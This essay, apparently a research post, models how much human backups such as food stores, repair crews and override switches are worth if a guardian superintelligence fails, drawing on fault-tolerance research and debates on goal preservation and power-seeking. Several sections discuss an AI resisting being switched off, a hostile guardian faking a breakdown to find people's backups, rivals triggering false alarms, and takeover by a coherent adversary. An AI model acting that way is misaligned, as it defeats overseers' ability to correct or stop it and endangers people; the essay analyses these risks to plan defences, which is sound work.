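Error-correcting memory would fix most errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could write the goals separately and compare them, as Tomasik suggests. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* proposes a deeper remedy: an early AI should have a limited task and should not contain a full description of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. Reversing its goal would then not direct it towards torture, because it would lack the information needed to find such outcomes. A commenter there doubts that an AI can learn what people value without also learning what they hate. This is a fair objection for a guardian that looks after every part of human life, but it has less force for a gatekeeper that only prevents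 a second superintelligence. If that goal were reversed, the gatekeeper would build superintelligences and could well kill everyone, but it would have no special interest in making people suffer.

Even so, according to the page, a machine powerful enough to save the world is always a small change away from one that could destroy it. If the guardian's goals are corrupted but its competence survives, food stores and repair crews offer people little hope. It would be better to stop the guardian before it acts on the corrupted goals. Designers could store several copies of the goals on separate hardware and have a simple circuit cut the guardian's power as soon as the copies disagree. The circuit would work only if the guardian could not tamper with it, and it would miss a mistake present in every copy. But when it worked, it would halt a corrupted guardian, and people who could run their own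 farms and power stations could tolerate a circuit that sometimes shut the guardian down by mistake.

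## Models of what a human backup is worth under each kind of failure

Whether people should pay for farms and power stations that they can run themselves depends on how often a guardian would fail in a way that those farms could help them survive. Nobody has measured this, but a simple formula separates the quantities that matter. For each kind of failure *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a failure, if one happens, is of that kind. Let *s*ᵢ be humanity's chance of surviving it without a backup, and *b*ᵢ the chance of surviving it with one. The backup's value is then

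*V* = Σ *p*ᵢ · (*b*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ),

which is the survival chance that the backup adds in each kind of failure, weighted by how common that kind is.

### An illustrative example

Suppose there are only two kinds of failure, and take some invented numbers. Against a coherent adversary, the backup raises humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 2%. In a partial failure, it raises the chance from 30% to 60%. The backup doubles the chance both times, but it adds 1 percentage point against the adversary and 30 points in the partial failure. If 40% of failures are partial,

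*V* = 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 1 = 12.6 percentage points.

Partial failures supply 12 of those 12.6 points, or about 95%.

Partial failures would supply most of the backup's value even if they were rare. If *q* is the share of failures that are partial, the two branches contribute equally when 30*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* is 1/31, or about 3.2%. Someone who thinks that 90% of guardian failures would produce an adversary should still expect most of the backup's value to come from the other 10%.

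| Share of failures that are partial | Value of the backup, in percentage points | Part of that value due to partial failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 23% |
| 3.2% | 1.9 | 50% |
| 10% | 3.9 | 77% |
| 40% | 12.6 | 95% |
| 80% | 24.2 | 99% |

When the share of partial failures drops from 40% to 10%, the backup loses more than two-thirds of its value, although partial failures still account for most of what remains. A backup can therefore be mainly valuable in partial failures even when they are unlikely, but it may no longer be worth its cost. Its value must also be multiplied by the chance that the guardian fails at all. If that chance is 10% over a century, the 12.6 points become about 1.3, and the 1.9 points about 0.2.

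The 30-point gain averages over very different events, from a sudden halt to a slow degradation. A fuller calculation would include a separate term for each.

### Prevention, response and resilience

A backup competes for money with other ways of avoiding extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to compare them. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild if it does become global. A risk has to get past all three, so the probability of extinction is

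*p* = *c* · *g* · *e*,

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

For a guardian, *c* is the chance of a dangerous failure, which better testing would lower. Repair crews and restart equipment mostly lower *g*, while food stores and scattered settlements mostly lower *e*. In the example, *g* · *e* is 70% for a partial failure without a backup. If the repair crews cut *g* and the stores cut *e* by a quarter each, the product falls to about 39%, close to the 40% assumed in the example.

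Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing relative changes in the three factors, because halving any one of them halves the whole risk. In relative terms, the backup reduces the chance of extinction by 43% in a partial failure (from 70% to 40%) but by only about 1% against an adversary (from 99% to 98%). If 40% of failures are partial, the overall reduction is about 14%, so tests that made every kind of failure 20% less likely would be a better use of the same money. If only 3.2% of failures are partial, the backup reduces the risk by about 2%, and even mediocre tests would reduce it more.

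They also point out that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. This favours prevention for anyone who mainly fears an adversary, since people can do little to lower *g* and *e* once a hostile superintelligence is loose. With a large enough budget, they would still fund all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out.

The multiplication leaves out how one layer affects another, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point about AI that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. For example, the engineers who test a guardian would probably also have to repair it. If a war killed them, *c* and *g* would rise together.

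### Risks that look for survivors

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify risks by how they would kill the last survivors. A burst of gamma rays could strike everywhere at once, and people could carry a virus with them wherever they go. In an "agency risk", someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. One of their examples is an AI that kills people to prevent them from interfering with its objectives. They think such an agent may get through the resilience layer more easily, because it can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. For example, a remote island is a good refuge from a virus but much less useful against an enemy that knows where it is.

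They suggest that resilience even against such agents might improve with measures that still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down, and cite Karim Jebari's proposal for isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people always inside. They do not estimate how much such measures would help. The 1% and 2% in the example are therefore deliberately pessimistic assumptions, in line with the capability-gap argument.

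A halted guardian would be closer to what they call a "capability risk", in which society loses an ability it needs for long-term survival. Extinction from such a loss might take hundreds or thousands of years. People who survived the first winter would have time to relearn how to make fertiliser or track diseases without being hunted.

If extinction would take so long, humanity's chance of surviving a partial failure might be far above the example's 30% without any special preparation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention Nick Beckstead's argument that new shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some of the same protection. If the backup raised survival in a partial failure only from 90% to 95%, the two branches would contribute equally when about 17% of failures were partial, and at the original 40% the backup would add just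 2.6 percentage points. This is a strong objection to buying a backup purely to prevent extinction, but a weaker one to backups in general, because the formula doesn't count the value of saving billions of lives in a disaster that humanity would have survived anyway.

### Threats that respond to the defence

Building a sea wall does not make the next storm choose another town. A human attacker might do exactly that, and Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, work out what this means for a government that has to pay for protection against both. In their model, the probability *P* that an attack causes damage depends on the attacker's effort *a* and on the defender's spending *d*. If the attacker sees the defence before choosing how hard to attack, the full effect of more spending is

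d*P*/d*d* = ∂*P*/∂*d* + (∂*P*/∂*a*) · (d*a*/d*d*).

The first term on the right is the direct benefit of the defence, which always lowers the probability of damage. The second is the effect of the attacker's reaction. It can raise the probability if the attacker works harder to make up for the stronger defence, or lower it if the attacker gives up because the attack is no longer worthwhile. In a natural disaster the second term is zero, so the defender gets only the direct benefit.

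One of their numerical examples starts with a single target. The attacker puts one unit of effort into it, and the defender spends one unit protecting it from attack and nothing protecting it from disasters. The example then adds a second target, which the attacker values thirty times as much, and the attacker moves all its effort there. Protecting the first target from attack is now pointless, so the defender does best to protect the second target from attack and the first only from disasters, spending slightly less in total.

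Zhuang and Bier conclude that hardening targets against attack tends to become less cost-effective as the number of targets grows. This makes protection against disasters relatively more attractive, along with "all-hazards" measures that help in any emergency. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) adds all-hazards protection as a separate option for the defender. Most human backup capacity belongs in this category. A hand pump, for example, works whatever caused the power cut.

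How well the lesson applies to a guardian depends on what the backup has to do. A repair crew needs its engineers, its access and its clean software all at once, so an adversary can stop it by removing whichever is easiest to remove. But if people live in scattered settlements, an adversary bent on extinction has to reach every settlement, including the well-defended ones. Against an adversary of limited means, scattering people is therefore a better use of resources than training a repair crew.

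Scattering settlements is still much more effective against an accident than against an adversary. If each of ten settlements has an even chance of surviving an untargeted disaster, and their fates are independent, the chance that all ten die is about one in a thousand. If an adversary finds a list of their locations, their fates are no longer independent and that estimate no longer applies.

Zhuang and Bier offer their model only for qualitative insight. They assume that each side knows the other's values and capabilities, which people could hardly know about a superintelligence. They also assume that the attacker has to sacrifice something to exert effort. An attacker far more capable than the defenders would sacrifice little, so it could exert enough effort to overcome any defence.

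### Machines that stop and machines that lie

For at least one task, computer scientists have worked out exactly how much harder it is to cope with lying machines than with broken ones. The task is to get a group of computers to agree on a decision when some of them are faulty. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents it as a story about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger, while traitors among them try to prevent agreement.

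With three generals, one traitor is enough to prevent a solution. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The commander may have sent two different orders, or the second lieutenant may be lying. The first lieutenant has the same evidence in both cases. Two towns could face the same problem if a guardian tells one that there is no plague and the other says the guardian warned it of one.

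Lamport and colleagues prove that coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. They assume that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that everyone can tell when a message is missing. If the generals can also sign their messages in a way nobody can forge, they can cope with any number of traitors.

Machines that only crash are easier to handle than machines that lie. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies networks in which messages eventually arrive within some time limit, but nobody knows the limit or when it will start to hold. There, a group needs 2*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* that crash and 3*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* that lie, even if signatures can't be forged. If the time limit is known and holds from the start, a group can survive any number of crashes. If there is no time limit,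 no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement when even one machine may crash.

If up to *f* machines in a group of *n* may fail, the group cannot safely wait for more than *n* − *f* answers, because the other *f* may never come. To prevent two contradictory decisions, any two sets of *n* − *f* machines must share at least one member. Two such sets always share at least *n* − 2*f* members, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. If faulty machines can give false answers, one shared member is not enough, because it may give each set a different answer. The sets must then share at least *f* + 1 members, so that at least one of them works correctly, and this requires *n* to be at least 3*f* + 1.

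Suppose that independent monitoring stations vote on whether the guardian has failed. The system would need seven stations to tolerate three that stop working, and ten to tolerate three that vote dishonestly. Protection against dishonest votes would therefore take only three more stations, which is surprisingly few and seems at first to count against the idea that preparations are useless against an adversary.

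But both thresholds require a limit on the number of faulty machines. Engineers can estimate how many stations will break down in a year from how often such equipment has broken before. They have no similar basis for estimating how many a hostile guardian could corrupt, and a method that worked on one station would probably work on the rest. If *f* can equal *n*, no number of stations is enough.

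### Backups that share the guardian's faults

Ordinary faults can also affect every station at once, even though engineers try to guard against such common-cause failures. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

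Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much the value of multiple safety measures depends on whether they fail independently. If ten measures each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

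Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately by different people fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in roughly 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed at once.

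About half of the faults involved more than one program. Several students who had to check whether three points lay on a straight line forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. The versions that failed together often came from different universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, so programmers tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

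Programs written by AI also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected from independent failures. Having the programs vote in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups made no mistakes.

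Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, the document that told every agent what to build. If several teams built guardians from one description of what people want, an ambiguity in that description could mislead all of them. Tests could not settle beforehand whether the guardians would fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish such independence for software that has to be extremely reliable.

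A backup that works differently from the guardian can therefore be better than a more reliable one that resembles it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stored copy of the guardian shares half of its faults and otherwise fails 5% of the time. After the guardian fails, the copy also fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 53%. A human crew that fails 40% of the time for unrelated reasons is the better backup, even though the copy fails one-eighth as often in normal times.

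The flap controls of the Airbus A310 followed this principle. According to Knight and Leveson, two different programs ran side by side, and if their results differed by too much, the system disconnected. The designers did not need to know which program was right, because the aircraft could fly and land safely using other procedures.

But people are not automatically independent of the guardian. A crew that gets all its maps, medicines and electricity from the guardian can be disabled by the same failure that disables the guardian. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer, and a printed repair manual would be an equally cheap precaution for the crew.

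### What it costs to have an override

Food stores do little harm if nobody ever needs them. But an override, which lets people switch the guardian off, can do a lot of harm, because people may use it on a guardian that is working properly.

In another invented case, suppose the guardian is faulty 1% of the time. People detect 90% of faults and raise a false alarm in 5% of checks on a healthy guardian. In 10,000 checks, the guardian will be faulty 100 times, and people will notice 90 of those faults. It will be healthy 9,900 times, and people will raise 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, will be real. If people switched the guardian off at every alarm, they would disable a healthy guardian more than five times for each time they stopped a faulty one.

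Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens while the guardian is off. Suppose the backup helps only if people detect the failure and switch the guardian off, and each check represents one year of service. At the example's 12.6 percentage points per failure, the backup raises the chance of survival by 0.01 × 0.9 × 12.6, or about 0.11 percentage points a year. False alarms disable a healthy guardian in about 5% of years, so the override is worth having only if each mistaken shutdown carries less than about a 2.3% risk of extinction. If only 3.2% of failures are partial, the limit drops to about 0.35%. Shutting down a guardian that was holding back several engineered plagues might well carry a risk above either limit.

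A second check helps. If people pull the switch only after two independent alarms, about 77% of the shutdowns are justified, although the share of faults they catch falls from 90% to 81%. The two checks must use different instruments, or a single bad sensor will set off both. People could also start with a partial, quickly reversible shutdown. The 1% figure may change over long service as faults accumulate.

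Dwork and colleagues point out that if a network treats every late reply as a sign of a fault, and its designers set the time limit too short, it could soon count every machine as faulty, even those that work. A guardian busy containing a plague might answer routine checks slowly, and people would then be most likely to switch it off when they needed it most.

An enemy could cause false alarms deliberately. A rival AI that raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would reduce the share of alarms that are genuine to about 4%. People would then either keep disabling a good guardian or stop believing the alarms, and either would benefit the rival.

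If a hostile guardian faked a breakdown and people believed it, they would use the backup meant for breakdowns, and the guardian would learn where the food was and who could repair its hardware. The backup might then lose even the 1 point it adds against an adversary in the example. *Infinite Potential* (2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes an exercise that suggests how confusing this could be. Participants had to advise the American president during a worldwide cyberattack, and later learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents "without known motives". A key need was to establish who was responsible, and even then participants would have had to find out whether the agents were following a strategy.

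### If backups do help against an adversary

The 1-point gain against an adversary most needs testing. RAND's recent work on countering a rogue AI supports a low figure, but only indirectly. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines drastic responses to a hostile AI that has spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AIs sent to fight it. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of them is reliable and all could do enormous damage to people.

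These are ways to attack an AI, whereas a backup is mostly a way to live without one. But human backups could also make a drastic countermeasure usable. Shutting down the internet would be terrible for a society whose food and water depend on it, but more tolerable if people could supply both without it. The example leaves out this benefit against an adversary.

Other writers are more hopeful. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, an optimistic one about designing practical safeguards for American infrastructure against a hostile superintelligence. The adversary might also be much weaker than a superintelligence. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that escapes human control but avoids building a more capable successor because it cannot be sure the successor would share its goals.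 People might hold out against such an AI for a long time.

If the backup added 10 points against an adversary instead of 1, its total value in the original example would rise from 12.6 to 18 points. Partial failures would supply two-thirds of that total, and the two kinds of failure would contribute equally if 25% of failures were partial. So the claim that backups are mainly valuable in partial failures is safe if adversaries are nearly unbeatable, but otherwise depends on how often each kind of failure actually occurs.

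The formula also leaves out deterrence, because it treats the *p*ᵢ as fixed. Suppose that over a century the guardian has a 6% chance of turning into an adversary and a 4% chance of a partial failure, and that the backup deters one betrayal in ten, so that the guardian goes on protecting people. The backup then reduces the chance of extinction by an adversary by about 0.65 percentage points, compared with 0.06 without deterrence. Its benefit against partial failures is 1.2 points. Even this weak deterrence would be worth about ten times as much as the help the backup gives once an adversary has attacked.

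In Zhuang and Bier's model, a defender can deter an attack completely only by moving first and letting the attacker see the defence. A backup meant to deter a guardian therefore has to be visible, while one meant to survive an attack is better hidden. People could advertise that they have stores and trained crews without revealing all the locations, but a superintelligence might find them anyway.

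A visible backup could also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, especially if it includes the means to replace the guardian. If the backup lowered survival against an adversary by 5 percentage points on average, it would do more harm than good whenever fewer than about 14% of failures were partial. Food stores and manual controls threaten a guardian far less than a rival guardian in storage does, so they are better backups to build first for people who worry about provoking an attack.

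## Arguments about whether a superintelligence would stay broken

Spare parts and trained crews are useful only if a guardian stays broken long enough for people to use them. A superintelligence might repair nearly all of its faults before anyone noticed them. It might also be so complicated that something in it was always going wrong. Both could be true, since frequent faults can still be brief. The value of a human backup depends on how often a fault is too severe for the machine to repair but mild enough to leave people alive and able to act.

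If *f* is the number of faults a year and *u* is the share of them in this range, a backup will be useful *f* · *u* times a year. For example, a hypothetical guardian might have 100 faults a year and repair a typical one in a second, but have one fault in a million that it cannot repair and people can survive. Engineers would call it unreliable if they counted faults and nearly perfect if they measured downtime, which is less than two minutes a year. The backup would be useful about once in 10,000 years.

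### Why a capable AI would repair itself

The best-known argument that a capable AI would look after itself comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes several "drives", which are tendencies an AI will have unless its designers counteract them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Like a guardian with a corrupted goal, the robot would resist being switched off. To protect its future wins, it would also harden its hardware, store its data redundantly with error detection, and copy itself to many places. It would be most careful to protect its utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes that defines its goals, because a change there could turn all its later work against its current goals.

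Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) allows for three exceptions. The first is a contrived goal that refers to its own stored value. The second is a set of goals so large that the AI deletes the parts it does not expect to need. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is an AI that gives itself a desire for retaliation and reveals it to an opponent as a deterrent. Omohundro thinks deletion is unlikely, but a guardian might be unusually prone to it, because after three quiet centuries, instructions for a danger it had never met could look like wasted space.

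The argument shows that a working guardian has a strong reason to repair itself, but not that it is able to. The argument is weakest for faults in the parts that look for faults, because a guardian that wrongly believes it is working properly has no reason to repair anything, however much it values its goals.

Some philosophers also doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) points out that rationality in this narrow sense only requires agents to take the means to the goals they have. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue any goal it has. This is a fair objection to the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals, but it gives little reason to expect guardians to drop theirs. An agent that judges a change of goals by its present ones will usually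 prefer to keep them, and designers can build in a reluctance to change, as Goertzel proposed.

### How error correction could preserve goals

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for millions of years or longer. Part of their case rests on digital error correction, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. The guardian stores its goals as a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. A slightly weakened 1 still reads as a 1, so small disturbances leave no trace.
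2. It keeps several copies in different places, so that one fire cannot damage them all.
3. At regular intervals it compares the copies bit by bit and accepts the majority value.
4. It rewrites any copy that disagrees, so that damage from one interval does not add to damage from the next.

A wrong bit survives only if most of the copies suffer the same error between two checks. If each bit has a probability *p* of flipping in that time, and there are three copies, the probability of a wrong majority is

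3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*².

Suppose the guardian's goals fill a billion bits, each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each day, and the guardian checks for errors daily. A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors a day. With three copies, one error would get through roughly once a year. With five, that would happen about once every 270,000 years. Seven copies would still be inexpensive to store, and an error would get through about once every 78 billion years, more than five times the age of the universe.

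These figures assume that the copies fail independently and that the comparison itself works. If a virus altered four of the seven copies in the same way, the altered version would be the majority, and the guardian would overwrite the three good copies with it. Error correction also preserves any mistake that was in the goals from the start, and it cannot prevent faulty machinery from misreading an intact copy.

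More basically, a guardian may not have a separate goal file. In today's neural networks, whatever goals the system has are spread over the billions of numbers that also hold its knowledge. Engineers could copy the whole network, but a guardian has to learn about new diseases and weapons, and restoring the original would erase what it had learned. They could keep a frozen copy to check the learning network's decisions, but the frozen copy would become less and less able to evaluate them. Error correction could therefore make random damage to stored goals a very rare cause of failure, but it offers much less protection against goals that drift as the guardian learns.

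### Why some faults may be unavoidable

Testing cannot rule out every fault in a complicated machine. A system with *n* two-way switches has 2ⁿ possible states. If it had only 90 switches, a computer testing a billion states a second since the Big Bang would still not have finished. Good design can greatly reduce the number of states to test. If engineers divide the 90 switches into nine groups of ten that do not affect one another, they have only 9,216 states to test. The number of possible states therefore limits what testers can rule out, but is little help in predicting how often the machine will fail.

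Stix and colleagues argue that failure is close to inevitable. An AI is in what they call a "state of vulnerability" when it has, or could obtain, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. A guardian would be in this state from its first day, because it would need those powers to do its work. People would keep control only if it avoided both misalignment and pure malfunction for its entire service. But people usually discover a malfunction only when it happens, so even designers who had solved misalignment could not show in advance that nothing else would go wrong. Stix and colleagues also call every deployment "a roll of the dice", because any change in the AI's abilities, permissions or surroundings renews the risk.

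This is a good reason to expect a guardian to malfunction at some point, but a weaker reason to expect a malfunction that matters. The "SolidGoldMagikarp" error was also a pure malfunction, and nobody lost control. Stix and colleagues call minor events that are easy to contain "deviation", but they do not estimate how many malfunctions would stay in that category. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that since nobody can prove that the AI is safe, people should assume that they will eventually lose control of it. That is a sensible way to plan for a guardian, but it does not provide an estimate of *u*.

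### Whether software grows old

A guardian might also get worse with age. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Why Does Software Rot?* (2016), defends the hypothesis that systems become more fragile and harder to adapt again as they adapt to their circumstances. He sees the same tendency in brains, species and individual cells. Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture from its content, which people can change without disturbing the rest. The architecture gets harder to change as the system builds more content on it. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock* describes the end of the process, when another patch costs more than a rewrite and the owners scrap the program.

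The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disagrees with Hanson. He restates Hanson's hypothesis as a law that covers even "advanced intelligences", and asks whether an artificial intelligence would grow old. His main counterexamples are Linux and Apache, two old programs that run much of the internet. Linux began as a tool for one type of personal computer, and programmers have since updated it so heavily that Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was at first. Hanson replies that such programs last because their core architecture still suits the problem they solve.

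If Hanson is right, a guardian's lifespan depends on how much its task changes. A guardian that only watched chip factories might run on the same architecture for centuries, but one that had to defend against every new weapon would eventually meet a threat that its architecture did not suit. It would probably keep running and handle old threats well while becoming slower and clumsier with new ones. People find this kind of slow degradation the hardest to notice.

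A superintelligence could respond by rewriting itself. According to Scalable Path, Hanson is sceptical of complete rewrites by human programmers because the old system keeps changing while they build the new one. A machine that could rewrite itself in a day would largely avoid this problem. It could also build itself from replaceable modules. In *More than death, fear decay*, Hanson notes that people can keep a car or a building in nearly original condition by replacing the parts that decay, but that complex systems such as firms rarely develop replaceable parts. The evidence on both sides is limited and comes from programs that people wrote and maintained. Regehr's *When Software Ages Badly* points out that people have been writing software for little more than half a century.

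### The chance of failure over a long service

Even a very reliable guardian will probably fail if it serves for long enough at a constant hazard rate. If *h* is the chance of a disabling fault per year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*hT*).

An annual chance of 1 in 10,000 gives a cumulative chance of about 2% over the 200 years that Goertzel's AI Nanny might serve, 9.5% over 1,000 years, and 63% over 10,000.

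Self-repair lowers the failure rate in proportion to the share of faults it fixes, so fixing 99% of disabling faults before they do harm cuts *h* from one in 10,000 to one in a million a year. Redundancy can do even better. If two guardians each fail at rate *h* and either can do the whole job, one of them fails at a rate of 2*h*. If repairs take *r* years, the other fails during the repair with a probability of about *hr*, so people lose both at a rate of about 2*h*²*r*. With one-year repairs and the original *h* of one in 10,000, that is 1 in 50 million a year.

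| | 200 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guardian, no self-repair | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One guardian, self-repair fixes 99% of faults | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two independent guardians, one-year repairs | 0.0004% | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| Two guardians, 1% of faults disable both | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

The last row shows how much common-cause failures raise the risk. If only one fault in a hundred disables both guardians, the risk over 10,000 years is about fifty times what it would be if the guardians failed independently, and faster repairs hardly reduce it.

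The hazard rate may not stay constant either. If the guardian deteriorated and the rate doubled every 500 years, a single guardian without self-repair would have about a 19% chance of failing within 1,000 years and a 99% chance within 3,000. If the guardian instead learned from its mistakes and halved its hazard rate every 500 years, its chance of failing would be only about 7%, even if it served forever. Long service therefore makes failure inevitable only if the hazard rate stays up. The only reason Stix and colleagues give to think it must is that changes in an AI's abilities and surroundings keep introducing new risks.

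Self-repair would also change which failures people face. Suppose the guardian repairs 990 of 1,000 faults. Of the other ten, seven leave people able to act, and three either kill everyone or create a coherent adversary, so a backup would be useful in 70% of failures. If better self-repair also fixed six of the seven milder faults and one of the three worst, only three failures would remain, and a backup would be useful in one of them. Better self-repair could therefore make failures rarer but increase the share that are disastrous, because mild faults are the easiest to fix.

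People can move *u* in the other direction. A town with its own supply of insulin, for example, has longer to act after the guardian stops, so preparing a backup increases the share of faults that people can survive, even if the guardian doesn't change.

### Whether a confused guardian would become coherent

A guardian whose parts worked against each other would give people time to act as long as it stayed confused, but Omohundro gives a reason to think it would not. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles without being better off. Competitors exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them. A self-improving AI would also look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and fix all those that did not take too many resources to fix. Omohundro concludes that it would come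 to behave like a rational economic agent, which maximises expected utility.

If this is right, a guardian with corrupted goals might waste resources on internal conflicts for a while, then resolve them and become a coherent adversary. People would have to repair or disable it before then. But if an inconsistent guardian had no rivals, nobody would exploit its inconsistency, and if it controlled the world's factories, it could waste a great deal without noticing. Any pressure to become coherent would then have to come from its own self-examination, which might be the part that was broken.

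In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the theory behind the argument. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as proof that any agent that does not maximise expected utility risks choosing a strategy that is worse by its own lights. Thornley went through these theorems and found none that proves this. The most famous, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, establishes that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not address whether an agent that violates those axioms risks choosing a worse strategy.

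One of the four axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from exact indifference because an exactly indifferent person would prefer the egg once it came with the dollar.

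An agent with such gaps can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose a guardian cannot rank a vaccination campaign against either a full quarantine or one with fewer ambulances. It might swap the full quarantine for the vaccinations, then swap the vaccinations for the quarantine with fewer ambulances. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. The guardian would then refuse the reduced quarantine, having turned down the full one, and keep the vaccinations. If it knows which choices are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has consistent strict preferences, this policy protects it from every loss of this kind and never requires it to act against a preference.

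Thornley's argument is convincing against the claim that every advanced AI *must* end up maximising expected utility, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shares the doubt. But Thornley's argument is only limited reassurance about a damaged guardian. Circular preferences waste resources, so a guardian that had them would still have a reason to remove them. Also, a coherent adversary, as defined here, only has to oppose people consistently. A guardian might be unable to rank quarantines against vaccinations and still strictly prefer to stay switched on.

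Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* lists two other contributions whose titles suggest a middle position. Rohin Shah claims in his title that coherence arguments "do not entail goal-directed behavior", and Katja Grace claims in hers that they "imply a force" for it. Both can be right, because a force may push a system toward goal-directed behavior without ever getting it there. Someone with a backup needs to know whether the guardian would become coherent before the recovery window closed, and measurements of incoherence in today's much weaker models are only weak evidence about that.

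### Whether a misaligned guardian would seek catastrophic power

A guardian could be coherent and have the wrong goals without endangering humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power, which many writers assume or argue follows from the first. The third and strongest is that they would pursue so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

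A guardian that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown why ordinary training errors should produce an AI that cares so little about people that it would sacrifice them for power. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a model can understand why a badly stated goal should not override everything else, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had the power to carry out the plan.

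Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In their model, an AI moves between states and collects a reward in each. For most ways of distributing the rewards, a choice that leads to more options is at least as good as one that leads to fewer. Shutdown leads to no further options, so most distributions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies by imagining "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the AI can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most distributions favour going there. So either designers have an easy way to make an AI harmless, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

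Thorstad adds that an AI's values are not assigned at random. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, that is not just luck, because their upbringing made the opposite preference unlikely. Training could do the same for an AI. This is a strong reply to worries about training but a weaker one to worries about damage, since a reversed sign or a faulty rewrite could change a guardian's values regardless of what it had learned. The argument therefore gives more reason to trust the goals of a new guardian than those of one with an undetected fault.

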